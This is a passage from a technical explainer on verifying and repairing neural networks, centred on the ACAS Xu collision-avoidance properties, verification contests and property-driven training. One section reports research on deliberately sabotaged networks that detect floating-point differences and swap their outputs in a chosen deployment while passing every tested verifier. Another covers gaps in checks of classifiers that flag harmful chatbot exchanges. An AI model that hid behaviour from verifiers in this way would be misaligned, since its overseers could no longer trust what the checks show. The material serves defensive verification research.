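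A verifier is still needed when the last column has a "no", because the "no" applies only at inputs where the network is accurate, and a test set can't establish accuracy at every input in a region.

### Properties that compare nearby inputs

The best-known property that involves other inputs is local robustness. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) defines a classifier as locally robust at an input *x* if it predicts the same class at every input within a distance *ε* of *x*. The aim is to rule out adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered very slightly to change the prediction.

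A safe-ordering constraint can't compare two outputs, but Bauer-Marquart and colleagues' image properties have much the same effect as such a comparison when the correct class *c* of a particular image is known. The precondition is that the input lies within *ε* of the image, and the postcondition is that *c* is the top class. If *c* is also the oracle's class throughout that neighbourhood, a network that is accurate everywhere in it satisfies the property.

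The test set, however, normally contains only the original image. A network can classify that image correctly and still fail to be robust because it misclassifies a slightly altered copy. A network can violate property 2, by contrast, without giving a wrong answer anywhere. Researchers often report verified-robust accuracy, the share of test points at which the classifier is both correct and provably robust.

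Local robustness can also contradict the oracle. Two inputs on either side of a border between classes can be closer together than *ε* and still have different correct answers, so a classifier that labels both correctly can't be robust at either. Leino and Fredrikson add that the choice of label is arbitrary for some pictures, such as those showing two subjects from different classes, and that confusing a leopard with a jaguar is an understandable mistake. They propose weaker properties for such cases.

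They start from top-*k* robustness, under which the set of the *k* highest-scoring classes must stay the same within *ε* of *x*. This isn't weaker than local robustness, although it sounds weaker. Suppose the scores at *x* are [10, 5, 4.9, 1] and each can move by up to 1 within *ε*. The top class is safe, because it can't fall below 9 and no other class can rise above 6. But the second and third classes can swap places, so the classifier can be robust for *k* = 1 and fail for *k* = 2. With the scores [10, 9.5, 2, 1], the classifier fails for *k* = 1 because the top two classes can swap places, but it is robust for *k* = 2 because no other class can overtake either of them.

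Leino and Fredrikson therefore define relaxed top-*K* robustness, which requires top-*k* robustness for at least one *k* from 1 to *K*. Both examples satisfy it for *K* = 2, and any locally robust input satisfies it. A variant, affinity robustness, also requires the stable set of classes to lie within a group the developer approved in advance. The group could be one of the CIFAR-100 groups, or "highway" and "pasture" in a satellite image classifier, because both can appear in the same picture.

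These relaxed guarantees suit a downstream consumer that receives the whole set of classes. If the consumer uses only the top class, relaxed top-2 robustness doesn't protect it, since the top class in the second example can still change. Ordinary top-2 robustness can fail even when the network is accurate at *x* and at every nearby input, because a change in the second-ranked class violates it.

### Grading unsafe outputs by severity

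All the properties so far are either satisfied or violated. Marzari and colleagues propose ranking unsafe outputs by severity instead. The analyst defines a set of safe classes and a larger set that adds some tolerable ones. If the network can output only safe classes for the inputs in question, it is safe for those inputs. If it can also output tolerable classes, but nothing worse, they call it "abstract safe".

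One of their examples is a robot that reads road signs. Many verifiers calculate a range for each score that is wider than the true range. If the range is 1 to 3 for "stop" and 2 to 4 for "yield", either score could be higher, so the verifier can't determine which sign the network will report. If the analyst puts both in a group of critical signs, the verifier may still be able to prove that the network won't classify the sign as an ordinary one, such as a speed limit.

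In the person-following robot experiment, the grades were limits on the robot's movements. When the person walked towards it, the robot was supposed to back away quickly without turning, but backing away slowly while turning was tolerable. Marzari and colleagues tested three disturbances to the robot's input: a patch of light, noise, and a partly failed sensor. The robot's response was not fully safe under any of them, so an ordinary check would have given the same result for all three. The grades showed that the response was still tolerable under the light and the noise, while the failed sensor could lead to a collision.

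The grades depend on the analyst's judgement, which Marzari and colleagues acknowledge is subjective. Grouping "stop" with "yield" treats mistaking either sign for the other as equally tolerable, but driving past a stop sign is worse than stopping unnecessarily at a yield sign. Marzari and colleagues suggest that the robot could slow down and stop at any critical sign. The grouping is reasonable for such a robot, but not for a vehicle that responds differently to each sign.

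For classifiers, these grades depend on which classes can be on top, so they don't distinguish between outputs that differ only in the lower ranks. But the same idea could apply to the lower ranks. For example, a milder version of the CIFAR-100 requirement could demand only that the top two classes share a group, which is also a safe-ordering constraint. The share of inputs that broke the strict version but not the milder one would show how often the network violated the requirement even though its second-ranked class was in the same group as its top class.

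## Checking a trained network and reading the violations found

A developer can test a trained network against a property by running it on a sample of inputs and looking for violations. The developer can also use a verifier, a program that either proves the property for every input meeting the precondition or returns a violation, unless it runs out of time.

Suppose a developer tests 5,000 independent inputs that meet the precondition and finds no violation. If the network breaks the property on a share *p* of such inputs, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰⁰⁰. That probability is 5% when *p* is about 0.06%, and lower when *p* is higher. The developer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the violation rate is at most about 0.06%. For other sample sizes, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

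The bound holds only for inputs drawn in the same way as the test inputs, so it may not hold in service if aircraft meet a different mix of encounters. It also doesn't rule out violations. A network that breaks the property on one input in a million would pass all 5,000 tests 99.5% of the time.

Inputs outside the precondition don't count towards the 5,000, because the property holds there automatically. The widest input ranges that Katz and colleagues use, those of property 7, allow distances up to 60,760 feet, ownship speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and intruder speeds up to 1,200. Only about 0.02% of that space meets the precondition of property 2, so 5,000 points drawn uniformly at random from it would include about one that counts, on average. A network that broke property 2 everywhere it applies would still pass such a test 37% of the time. Testers should therefore draw their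 sample from inside the precondition.

Testers can also search for violations instead of sampling inputs at random. A common method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts an input in the direction that brings the output closer to breaking the property. Any violation found this way shows that the network breaks the property, but a failed search doesn't prove that no violations exist.

### Turning property 2 into a search problem

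A verifier usually proves a property by showing that no violation exists. For property 2, this involves the following steps:

1. Negate the postcondition. A violation is an output where clear of conflict scores below all four other advisories: *y*₀ < *y*₁ and *y*₀ < *y*₂ and *y*₀ < *y*₃ and *y*₀ < *y*₄.
2. Add the precondition, with its limits on the distance and the two speeds.
3. Add the equations that connect the network's inputs to its scores.
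4. Look for values that satisfy all of these conditions at once. If some exist, they include a violating input. If none exist, the property holds.

Property 5, which requires strong right to rank first, takes more work to verify. It is violated if any of the other four advisories outscores strong right, so the verifier has to rule out all four cases.

The third step is the difficult one. Each of the network's 300 hidden units computes a weighted sum *z* of the values in the previous layer, plus a constant, and then outputs max(0, *z*), a function called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU. A unit is active when *z* is positive and inactive when its output is 0. If the active units were known in advance, every condition would be linear, and the simplex algorithm, a standard method, could solve the problem. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

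A tiny invented network shows how a verifier can avoid trying every combination. It has one input *x*, two hidden units and three scores:

- *h*₁ = max(0, *x* − 0.4) and *h*₂ = max(0, *x* − 0.8)
- *y*₀ = 1 − 2*h*₁ + *h*₂, *y*₁ = 0.5 and *y*₂ = 3*h*₁

The property is that class 0 never has the lowest score when *x* is between 0 and 0.6. The second unit is always inactive in this range, because *x* − 0.8 is at most −0.2, so only the first unit needs two cases. If the first unit is inactive, the scores are 1, 0.5 and 0, and class 0 has the highest score. If it is active, *y*₀ = 1.8 − 2*x*, which is at least 0.6 and therefore above *y*₁. Neither case contains a violation, so the property holds for every *x* in the range, including values nobody has tested.

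The precondition can be extended to all *x* between 0 and 1. In the case where the first unit is active and the second is inactive, *x* = 0.7 gives scores of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. Class 0 ranks last, so the verifier returns 0.7 as a violation and can stop without checking the remaining cases.

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, puts off splitting for as long as it can. It starts with trial values that may break some of the conditions, and repairs them one at a time. If a unit's output doesn't match its input, for example, it changes one to fit the other, which may break another condition. It splits a unit into two cases only after repairing that unit five times. Along the way, it narrows the range of values each unit can take, which often settles whether a unit is active or inactive. Katz and colleagues often needed to split only about 10% of the units.

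Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponentially long on some networks.

### What Reluplex found in 2017

The table below summarises the results that Katz and colleagues reported for the ten properties. The times are totals over the queries that finished.

| Property | Networks | Proved | Violated | Timed out | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
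| 1 | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2 | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
| 3 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

This was a large advance at the time. Katz and colleagues gave eight simpler queries to five general-purpose solvers with a limit of four hours each, and the best of them solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each in at most 93 seconds.

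A timeout does not show whether a network satisfies a property. Reluplex timed out on property 7, which covers almost the whole input range of the single network it applies to, and found neither a proof nor a violation.

Of the 36 violations, 35 are of property 2, the only one of the ten that restricts the ranking below the top class. The networks may or may not have been accurate at those 35 inputs. Checking this would require comparing the network's top class at each input with the correct advisory in the ACAS Xu table, and Katz and colleagues report no such comparison.

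The results also don't show how common the violations are. Reluplex stops at the first one it finds, so a network with a single bad input gets the same result as a network that fails throughout the region. Testing random inputs that satisfy the precondition could give an estimate of the rate, so it is useful even after a verifier has found a violation.

### Is the network wrong, or the property?

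Katz and colleagues interpreted the violations of properties 2 and 8 in opposite ways. They report that the violations of property 2 were acceptable and attribute them to the networks' tendency to repeat the previous advisory.

This explanation is incomplete. It accounts for the network ranking a turn first, which property 2 allows, but not for it ranking clear of conflict below all four turns, which the property forbids. If the previous advisory was weak left, a preference for repeating it might raise the score of weak left, and perhaps of strong left, but it gives no obvious reason to rank both right turns above clear of conflict.

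The behaviour may still be acceptable. If the table also ranks clear of conflict last at these inputs, the networks have copied it correctly and the property is wrong. Otherwise, the networks have made an error in the lower ranks, which could matter when several intruders are nearby. ACAS X rates each advisory by its lowest score across the intruders, so a very low score for clear of conflict against one distant, harmless intruder could cause an unnecessary turn.

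When the previous advisory was weak left and the intruder is at a large vertical separation, property 8 requires the network to continue with weak left or switch to clear of conflict. Reluplex found an input where the network violated this property and disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown signs of the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it.

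A violation shows that the network and the property conflict, but deciding which is wrong takes a third source of information. For ACAS Xu, that source is the table. Where no such reference exists, an expert must judge the violating input, preferably without knowing how much it would cost to retrain the network. If the expert decides that the property is too strict, the developer should write down the corrected property and verify the network again. Dismissing the violation instead would leave the developer with no proven statement about the region.

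### What verifiers can handle now

Verifiers have improved a great deal since Reluplex, and the annual VNN-COMP contest is the best public record of their progress. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams entered that year, one of which withdrew, and that there were 25 benchmarks. The 2026 contest had 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. A tool gets 10 points for each correct answer, whether a proof or a violation, and loses 150 for each incorrect one.

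The most successful tools now use bound propagation instead of Reluplex's method. Bound propagation calculates a range for each unit from the ranges in the previous layer. In the tiny network above, if *x* is between 0 and 0.6, then *h*₁ is between 0 and 0.2 and *h*₂ is 0, so *y*₀ is between 0.6 and 1. Since *y*₁ is 0.5, class 0 can't be last, and the proof needs no case split. If *x* can be anything from 0 to 1, the calculated range for *y*₀ is −0.2 to 1.2, which is too wide to show whether class 0 can be last. The tool divides the problem into smaller ones, by splitting either the input range or a unit, and tries again. Graphics processors can work on many of these smaller problems at once.

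In the 2026 contest, the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, according to Ladner and colleagues. Of the problems it solved, it proved the property in 1,982 and found a violation in 1,182. Basic methods can now solve much of the contest. One entrant, SuperSimple, searches for violations by gradient descent and then tries bound propagation without splitting, and it solved 46% of the problems.

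The ACAS Xu benchmark allows 116 seconds per problem, whereas Reluplex took an average of 39 minutes for each violation of property 2 and 50 hours for property 6. The benchmark also applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks, including those that Katz and colleagues exempted. This is reasonable for comparing verifiers, since finding a violation tests a verifier as well as proving a property does, but some of the violations are in networks that the property wasn't meant to cover.

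The other benchmarks cover a wide range of properties:

- **Robustness:** an image classifier keeps its prediction when the pixels change slightly.
- **Output ranges:** a network that predicts the remaining life of an aircraft component gives a value within an expected range.
- **Monotonicity:** a network that estimates the size of a database query's result gives a larger output for a larger input.
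- **Control:** a network that certifies a controller as safe meets its conditions throughout the space of possible states.
- **Physical limits:** a network that plans the flow of electricity through a grid doesn't exceed the limits by more than a set tolerance.

Property 2 appears to be the only property described in the 2026 report that restricts the order of classes below the top, although one benchmark reuses ACAS Xu problems with modified networks. The contest therefore provides little direct evidence on how well verifiers handle such properties. The format allows them, because a violation can be any combination of linear conditions joined by "and" and "or".

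The CIFAR-100 ordering requirement would be feasible to write down for the area around a single image. If a verifier has already shown that the predicted class doesn't change there, a violation needs one of the other four classes in the group to score below one of the 95 outside it. That gives 380 possible violations, compared with 99 for ordinary robustness. A proof for all possible images would be harder. The contest's CIFAR-100 benchmark covers only small neighbourhoods of 100 test images for each of two networks.

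A network's size is only a rough guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest network in the 2026 contest has 138 million parameters, compared with about 13,000 for an ACAS Xu network, but some of its verification problems allow only one pixel to change. The contest's vision transformers have only about 70,000 parameters because their designers had to keep them shallow and narrow to make verification possible.

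Timeouts also remain common on hard problems. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, Kaulen trained six image classifiers to be easy to prove robust, then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier timed out on 5% of the images overall and on 14% for the worst network. A report that gives the share of inputs verified should also give the share that timed out, because the unverified inputs are not all violations.

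### Can a proof be wrong?

Anyone can confirm a violation by running the network on the input, but a proof is harder to check. Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect or unsupported answers from eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition. Most of these answers came from one tool, which had a late bug in the code that outputs its violations. The winner gave one such answer. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding tool.

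The contest's organisers can miss false proofs, because they can normally refute a tool's claim that a property holds only if another tool finds a violation. Two of the benchmarks are meant to catch such errors. One consists of problems with known answers, and the other includes networks with hidden violations that standard searches are unlikely to find. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check.

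Rounding is another source of error. Computers normally store numbers to a limited precision, in a format called floating point, and round each result. Reluplex does too, because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues had it measure the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and recompute its equations when the error exceeded one in a million. They acknowledge that this increases confidence in the results but doesn't guarantee their correctness.

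Even a verifier with perfect arithmetic couldn't fully guarantee how the network on the aircraft behaves, because that network also rounds. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish the theoretical network, which uses exact real numbers, from the deployed one, which runs in floating point on particular hardware. The order of operations can change the deployed network's output, but not the theoretical network's. For example, in one standard format with rounding down, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when calculated from left to right, because the format can't represent 2⁵³ + 1. Reordered as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, it gives 1. On parallel hardware the order can vary from one run to the next, so the same network may give slightly different scores for the same input.

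Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier's result can hold for the theoretical network but not for the deployed one. They then built networks that detect these differences and change their behaviour in a chosen environment, for instance by swapping the classes. None of the verifiers they tested detected the hidden behaviour.

These networks were deliberately sabotaged, so the result doesn't suggest that the ACAS Xu proofs are wrong. It matters most to someone who receives a network from an untrusted supplier. For an honestly trained network, rounding differences will usually be tiny and will matter only where two scores are nearly equal. A developer could allow for them by proving a stronger property, such as that some advisory scores lower than "clear of conflict" by a small margin that exceeds the largest rounding difference possible in the deployed system. Szász and colleagues also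 mention fixed-point arithmetic, which can keep the rounding error within known limits.

Near-ties also affect violations. Earlier contests accepted violations that met the conditions only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could report a violation of it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers began running each reported input through a fixed version of the network software. A violation now counts against another tool's proof only if it meets every condition exactly. If the scores miss by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported the violation still gets its points, but the other tool's proof stands. Developers who receive a violation from a verifier should do the same check with the software that will run in service.

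### Text classifiers that failed every region check

Properties of text are difficult to verify because verification requires a continuous range of inputs, and there is no obvious range of sentences around a given sentence. One solution is to define the range in terms of the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried this on three classifiers that flag harmful exchanges with a chatbot. They trained the classifiers starting from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. On a test set of 200 exchanges, the classifiers were 90%, 80% and 98.5% accurate.

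Each classifier turns an exchange into a list of activations *x*, and its final layer computes a single score, *σ*(*w* · *x* + *b*), where *w* and *b* are learned parameters and *σ* converts any number to a value between 0 and 1 while preserving order. The classifier flags the exchange if the score exceeds a threshold. Kezins and colleagues collected the activations of 10,000 exchanges labelled harmful and drew boxes around them, rotating the boxes to fit tightly. The safety property was that the classifier flags every point in every box.

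This property is easy to check because it involves only the final layer. The lowest score in a box is at the corner where each activation takes its lower limit if its weight is positive and its upper limit if its weight is negative. If that score exceeds the threshold, so does every score in the box. All three classifiers failed the check, both with a single box and with several smaller ones, at both thresholds Kezins and colleagues tried.

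The failing points may not correspond to any text, which weakens the result. A corner of a box combines extreme values of all the activations, and the earlier layers might never produce that combination. Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they can't convert a failing point back into a prompt and that their method doesn't verify the earlier layers.

The property itself also looks wrong for GPT-2. Kezins and colleagues tested the boxes on 200 held-out exchanges, 100 harmful and 100 benign. GPT-2's single box contained 83% of the harmful ones, but only 56% of the exchanges inside it were harmful, so it must have contained about 65 of the benign ones too. A classifier that correctly left those 65 unflagged would violate the property. This objection doesn't apply to BERT, whose boxes contained almost no benign exchanges. Llama's single box contained only 23% of the held-out harmful exchanges,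 so even a successful proof would have left most of them uncovered.

The contest's own text benchmark uses much smaller regions. Each box encloses the representations of one sentence and its reworded versions, so the points inside are more likely to share a meaning, though they don't necessarily correspond to real sentences.

Kezins and colleagues found real failures by running the classifiers on the 10,000 harmful exchanges. The lowest scores were far below the standard thresholds: 0.070 against 0.48 for BERT, 0.002 against 0.37 for GPT-2, and 0.003 against 0.80 for Llama. A single box contains every exchange used to build it, so one score below the threshold is enough to make the box fail. Here, an ordinary test would have led to the same verdict as the single-box check, with actual text as evidence.

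The Llama classifier caught all 100 harmful exchanges in the original test set. By the rule of three, this result is compatible with missing up to 3% of harmful exchanges, or 300 in 10,000. That bound is too optimistic because Kezins and colleagues chose the threshold using the same 100 exchanges.

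## Training or repairing the network, and what it costs in accuracy

A developer who finds violations and decides that the property is right can either correct the network's output at run time or change the network itself, by training it differently or editing its parameters. Both ways of changing the network can turn correct answers into wrong ones.

Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, does little to constrain the order of the incorrect classes and doesn't use the table's score values. Julian and colleagues needed those values, so they started from the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the network's scores and the table's.

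A network trained with this loss gave accurate scores but often the wrong advisory. In many states the table's two best advisories have almost the same score, so a small error can reverse them. Suppose the table scores weak left 10 and strong left 9.8, while the network scores them 9.8 and 9.9. Both scores are within 0.2 of the table's, but the network's advisory is strong left instead of weak left. When the table's advisory was a turn, the trained network gave the same advisory only 72–74% of the time.

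Julian and colleagues then used an asymmetric loss, which multiplies the squared error by a factor when the network scores the table's best advisory too low or any other advisory too high. The factor for the best advisory is four times the factor for the others, because there are four others. Errors in the opposite directions get only the ordinary squared error, since they widen the best advisory's lead. With this loss, the network kept 90–94% of the table's turns.

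The asymmetric loss does not protect the order of the other four advisories, and it may even make violations of property 2 more likely. Suppose the best advisory is weak left, and the table puts clear of conflict fourth with a score of 1.0, just above strong right with 0.9. A network that gives clear of conflict 0.8 and strong right the correct 0.9 has put clear of conflict last. The loss penalizes this only lightly, because the error is small and in the direction it penalizes less. It still pulls the score back towards 1.0, and a network that fitted the table perfectly would rank every advisory correctly. But when the fit is imperfect, the penalty for an error depends on its size and direction, not on whether it swaps two lower advisories.

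### Turning property 2 into a penalty

Property-driven training adds the property itself to the loss. The network minimises

prediction loss + *λ* · penalty,

where the penalty measures how far an output is from satisfying the property, and *λ* sets how much that matters relative to the prediction loss. Training works by following gradients, so the developer has to translate the property's logic into arithmetic. One common translation has three rules:

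- *y*ᵢ < *y*ⱼ becomes max(0, *y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ), which is zero if the comparison holds and otherwise gives the size of the shortfall.
- "And" becomes the largest of the penalties it joins.
- "Or" becomes the smallest, because satisfying one alternative is enough.

Property 2 requires at least one other advisory to score below clear of conflict. In the output [100, 900, 300, 140, 500], clear of conflict scores 100. Comparing it with the other four advisories gives penalties of 800, 200, 40 and 400, and the penalty for the property is the smallest of these, 40. Training reduces this penalty by raising the score of clear of conflict or lowering that of strong left, until strong left has the lower score.

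Neither change affects weak left, the correct top class. Property 2 never requires a different top class, so if a network loses accuracy when a developer trains it for property 2 alone, the loss comes from the training method or the network's limited size. A network uses the same weights for every input, so fixing one output can disturb others.

Training can use only some of the infinitely many inputs the property covers. A common approach is to use projected gradient descent to search near each training example for the input with the highest penalty, and then adjust the weights to reduce the penalty there.

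### Faults in the translation

Researchers call a set of translation rules like this a differentiable logic. Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, say it is unclear which of these logics is best for training. Two other papers from 2026 identify faults in these logics and propose a replacement, Quantitative Linear Logic (QLL).

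One fault is that the penalty stops at zero. It is flat wherever an output satisfies the property, so the search has no gradient to follow to a nearby violation. Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (2026). Their property required the correct digit's score to stay above a fixed threshold when the pixels changed slightly. It contains no "and" or "or", so the logics differed mainly in whether the penalty stopped at zero or went below it. When the network was trained with DL2, an older logic whose penalty stops at zero, a verifier could prove the property for 24% of the test images it checked. This rose to 93% with either QLL or a second logic whose penalty also goes below zero. All three networks were about 97.5% accurate.

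Taking the smallest or largest penalty causes another problem. In the property 2 example, the penalty depends only on clear of conflict and strong left, so the other three advisories receive no training signal. Capucci, Atkey and colleagues (2026), in *Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic*, warn that this can make results fragile. QLL replaces the smallest of the values *a*₁ to *a*₄ with a smooth approximation:

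−(1/*p*) · log(exp(−*p* · *a*₁) + … + exp(−*p* · *a*₄))

Here each *a* is the score of another advisory minus the score of clear of conflict, and *p* controls how closely the formula follows the true minimum. Dividing the scores in the example by 100 and setting *p* to 1 gives strong left 81% of the signal, weak right 16% and strong right 2%.

This smoothness has a price. Varnai and Dimarogonas proved in 2020 that no way of combining two real numbers can have all three of these features:

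- Combining a value with itself gives the same value.
- The grouping of the values doesn't matter.
- Improving either value always improves the result.

QLL gives up the first, so "A or A" gets a different value from "A". For property 2, the smooth value can therefore be below zero, which should indicate that the property holds, even when it is broken. If clear of conflict scores 0.4 below each of the other four advisories, the true minimum is 0.4, a violation, but the formula gives about −0.99 with *p* = 1. With *p* = 5, it gives 0.12, which has the right sign, but a smaller violation could still be missed.

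DL2's guarantee applies only when the penalty is exactly zero, which Capucci and colleagues point out never happens in practice. For properties built from comparisons with "and", "or" and "not", they prove that the QLL loss corresponds exactly to a graded measure of how provable the property is. This gives intermediate values a logical meaning, but it doesn't establish how low the loss must be before the property holds throughout a region. Flinkow and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such bound, so developers still have to run a verifier on the trained network.

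### Passing an attack and passing a proof

Flinkow and colleagues also tested an ordering property on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes and shoes. If the correct class is a type of clothing, the network must score it above every type of footwear, and vice versa, even when each pixel changes by up to 0.1. An output that gives the correct class the highest score can't break this rule. The rule is meant to keep mistakes within the right group, so the network might confuse a shirt with a coat but not with a boot.

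The table gives percentages averaged over five training runs. "Survived attack" is the share of test images for which a gradient search found no violation. The last three columns show a verifier's results on a random sample of the test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per problem. The logic STL is adapted from one for describing signals over time.

| Training | Accuracy | Survived attack | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
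|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.4 | 35.8 | 19.0 | 79.2 | 1.8 |
| DL2 | 86.9 | 99.8 | 31.0 | 32.4 | 36.6 |
| STL | 87.2 | 99.8 | 25.8 | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| QLL | 85.2 | 99.0 | 87.2 | 0.8 | 12.0 |

The DL2 and STL networks had become hard to attack but were still unsafe. They did slightly better than QLL against the attack, but the verifier found violations for about a third of the images with DL2, compared with less than 1% with QLL.

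QLL lowered accuracy by about two percentage points, but some of that could be chance because its accuracy varied by about as much between runs. The drop is unlikely to come from a conflict between the property and the correct labels. The two could conflict only if an image of clothing and an image of footwear were so alike that the regions around them overlapped. Without such an overlap, some function satisfies the property and gets every label right, though a small network may be unable to represent it or training may not find it.

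These results don't settle which logic is best, because they come from QLL's own developers, who describe their experiments as purely demonstrative. QLL also did much worse on another task, recognising the visible faces of a die, where the network must report exactly one face from each opposite pair. The verifier could prove this for only 15% of images with QLL, compared with 6% after ordinary training.

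### Making a zero penalty count as a proof

*ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) avoids the gap between attack and proof by calculating the penalty from bounds on the outputs for all inputs in a region. It computes these bounds with the same kind of bound propagation that verifiers use. Its example is a small network for a car. The network receives the speed and direction of a nearby object and scores two actions, "report" and "ignore". The property is that "report" must score higher if the object is in front of the car and is stationary or getting closer.

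For the untrained network, the bounds put "report" between −4.25 and 6.25 and "ignore" between 0.125 and 7.625. In the worst combination, "report" is at its lowest and "ignore" at its highest, so "ignore" leads by 11.875. The penalty is proportional to this lead. If training reduces the penalty to zero, even the worst combination satisfies the property, so it holds for every input in the region.

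But the bounds may be too wide. When Lin and colleagues halved the region along each input, the worst lead in any part fell from 11.875 to 9.125. The higher figure therefore came from a combination of scores that no real input produces, and training against it would have wasted some of the network's flexibility. ART alternates between adjusting the weights and splitting the region into smaller parts. In this example, the penalty reached zero in all 76 parts after 11 rounds.

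Leino and colleagues report ART's results on the ACAS Xu networks, measuring accuracy as agreement with the original networks. All 45 networks were safe after training with ART. The 36 that had been unsafe agreed with the originals on 94.4% of test points, and the nine that had already been safe agreed on 94.3%.

The nine safe networks had no violations to remove but lost as much accuracy as the others, so the method must be responsible for their loss and probably for most of the loss in the others. The test points for the 36 unsafe networks support this. None of those points had a violation that required a different top class, so a network could have kept every original answer on them and still satisfied the properties.

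ART had a similar effect on a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. This network has 500 properties, each requiring the same prediction throughout a small region around a particular input. ART raised the number of properties satisfied from 328 to 481 but lowered accuracy from 99.9% to 96.8%. Leino and colleagues found that all 500 properties can hold at once and that the original network broke none of them at the test points, so satisfying the properties did not require losing three percentage points of accuracy. ART also left 19 properties unsatisfied, since training is not guaranteed to bring the penalty to zero.

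Fixing a violation of some properties requires changing the network's prediction. Property 8, for example, allows only "clear of conflict" or "weak left" as the top advisory. If the label was copied from the original network's answer, the change counts as a loss of accuracy. It may still be an improvement, because the original network disagreed with the ACAS Xu table at the violation that Reluplex found.

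Misstating a property can also create a real conflict between safety and accuracy. The introduction to *ART* describes the rule for slow, distant intruders as requiring the advisory "clear of conflict", whereas property 2 only requires that this advisory not be ranked last. This may be loose wording, but a network trained to satisfy the stronger rule could never advise a turn in that region, even where a turn is correct.

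### Finding violations and retraining

If a network is already accurate, repairing it may disturb it less than training it again from scratch. SpecRepair, the tool that Bauer-Marquart and colleagues built, works in a loop:

1. Express the property as a function that is negative exactly when the output breaks it. For property 2, this is *y*₀ minus the lowest of the other four scores, which gives 100 − 140 = −40 for the example output.
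2. Search the inputs that meet the precondition for the one where this function is lowest.
3. Resume training from the current weights, using the original loss plus a penalty for each violation found so far. If a violation survives the training, double the weight of its penalty and train again.
4. Repeat the search. When it finds no more violations, run a verifier. If the verifier finds one, go back to step 3.

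Training keeps the original loss throughout, so the network continues to train on its normal task while the penalties remove the violations. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues had no access to the ACAS Xu training data, so they used random inputs with the original network's outputs instead.

SpecRepair was compared with three other methods on 36 repair problems, with a limit of three hours for each. The last three columns show medians.

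| Method | Repaired | Agreement with original | Average change in scores | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 0.1 | 9.6 minutes |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 1,996 | 10 seconds |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 6.0 | 3 hours |
| Minimal modification | 0 | – | – | 3 hours |

Of the 36 problems, 33 involved property 2 alone, and these account for every success in the table. No method repaired the networks for property 7, property 8 or a combination of five properties. SpecRepair's high agreement therefore applies to property 2, which never requires a new top class, and may not hold for properties that do.

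For the same reason, none of nRepair's 12-percentage-point loss was necessary. nRepair sends violating inputs to a modified copy of the network and is meant to preserve only the correct class, not its score. In ACAS Xu's weighted sum, a change of almost 2,000 could overwhelm the scores from all the other states, even if every top class were correct.

Accuracy after a repair can also mislead, because the repair includes extra training. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues repaired a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, to make it robust around particular images. The network was 58.6% accurate before the repair, and its median accuracy afterwards was 69.6%, probably because the original had not finished learning its normal task. On MNIST, where the original network was already 97.8% accurate, the median after repair was 96.0%. To isolate a repair's effect on accuracy,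 a developer should compare the repaired network with a copy of the original given the same amount of extra training without the penalties.

The loop may also never end, because each round of training can create new violations while removing old ones. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, proved that such a loop always ends for linear classifiers and single ReLU units, but can fail to end for ReLU networks if the property covers an unbounded set of inputs. They could not settle the question for networks with bounded inputs, which is the case relevant to ACAS Xu.

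Their theory suggests always training on the worst violation, because the loop may not end if it uses arbitrary ones. In practice, they repaired the ACAS Xu networks faster with a verifier that stops at the first violation it finds. Training on the worst violations often took fewer rounds, but finding them usually took more time than this saved. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, who used an approximate search instead of a verifier, found that the worst violations led to more successful repairs. A developer might therefore start with the violations that are quickest to find and switch to the worst ones if the loop stalls.

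### Editing the weights directly

Another approach is to calculate a small change to the weights that provably removes the violations. The minimal modification method in the table (Goldberger and colleagues, 2020) uses a verifier to find such a change, but it was too slow for the ACAS Xu networks.

A 2021 method by Sotoudeh and Thakur is guaranteed to finish and to find the best repair of its kind, but according to Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, it can handle only two-dimensional input regions for networks of this size. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, so the method could, for example, repair a network for every position of the intruder at one heading and one pair of speeds. Property 2 covers every heading and a range of speeds.

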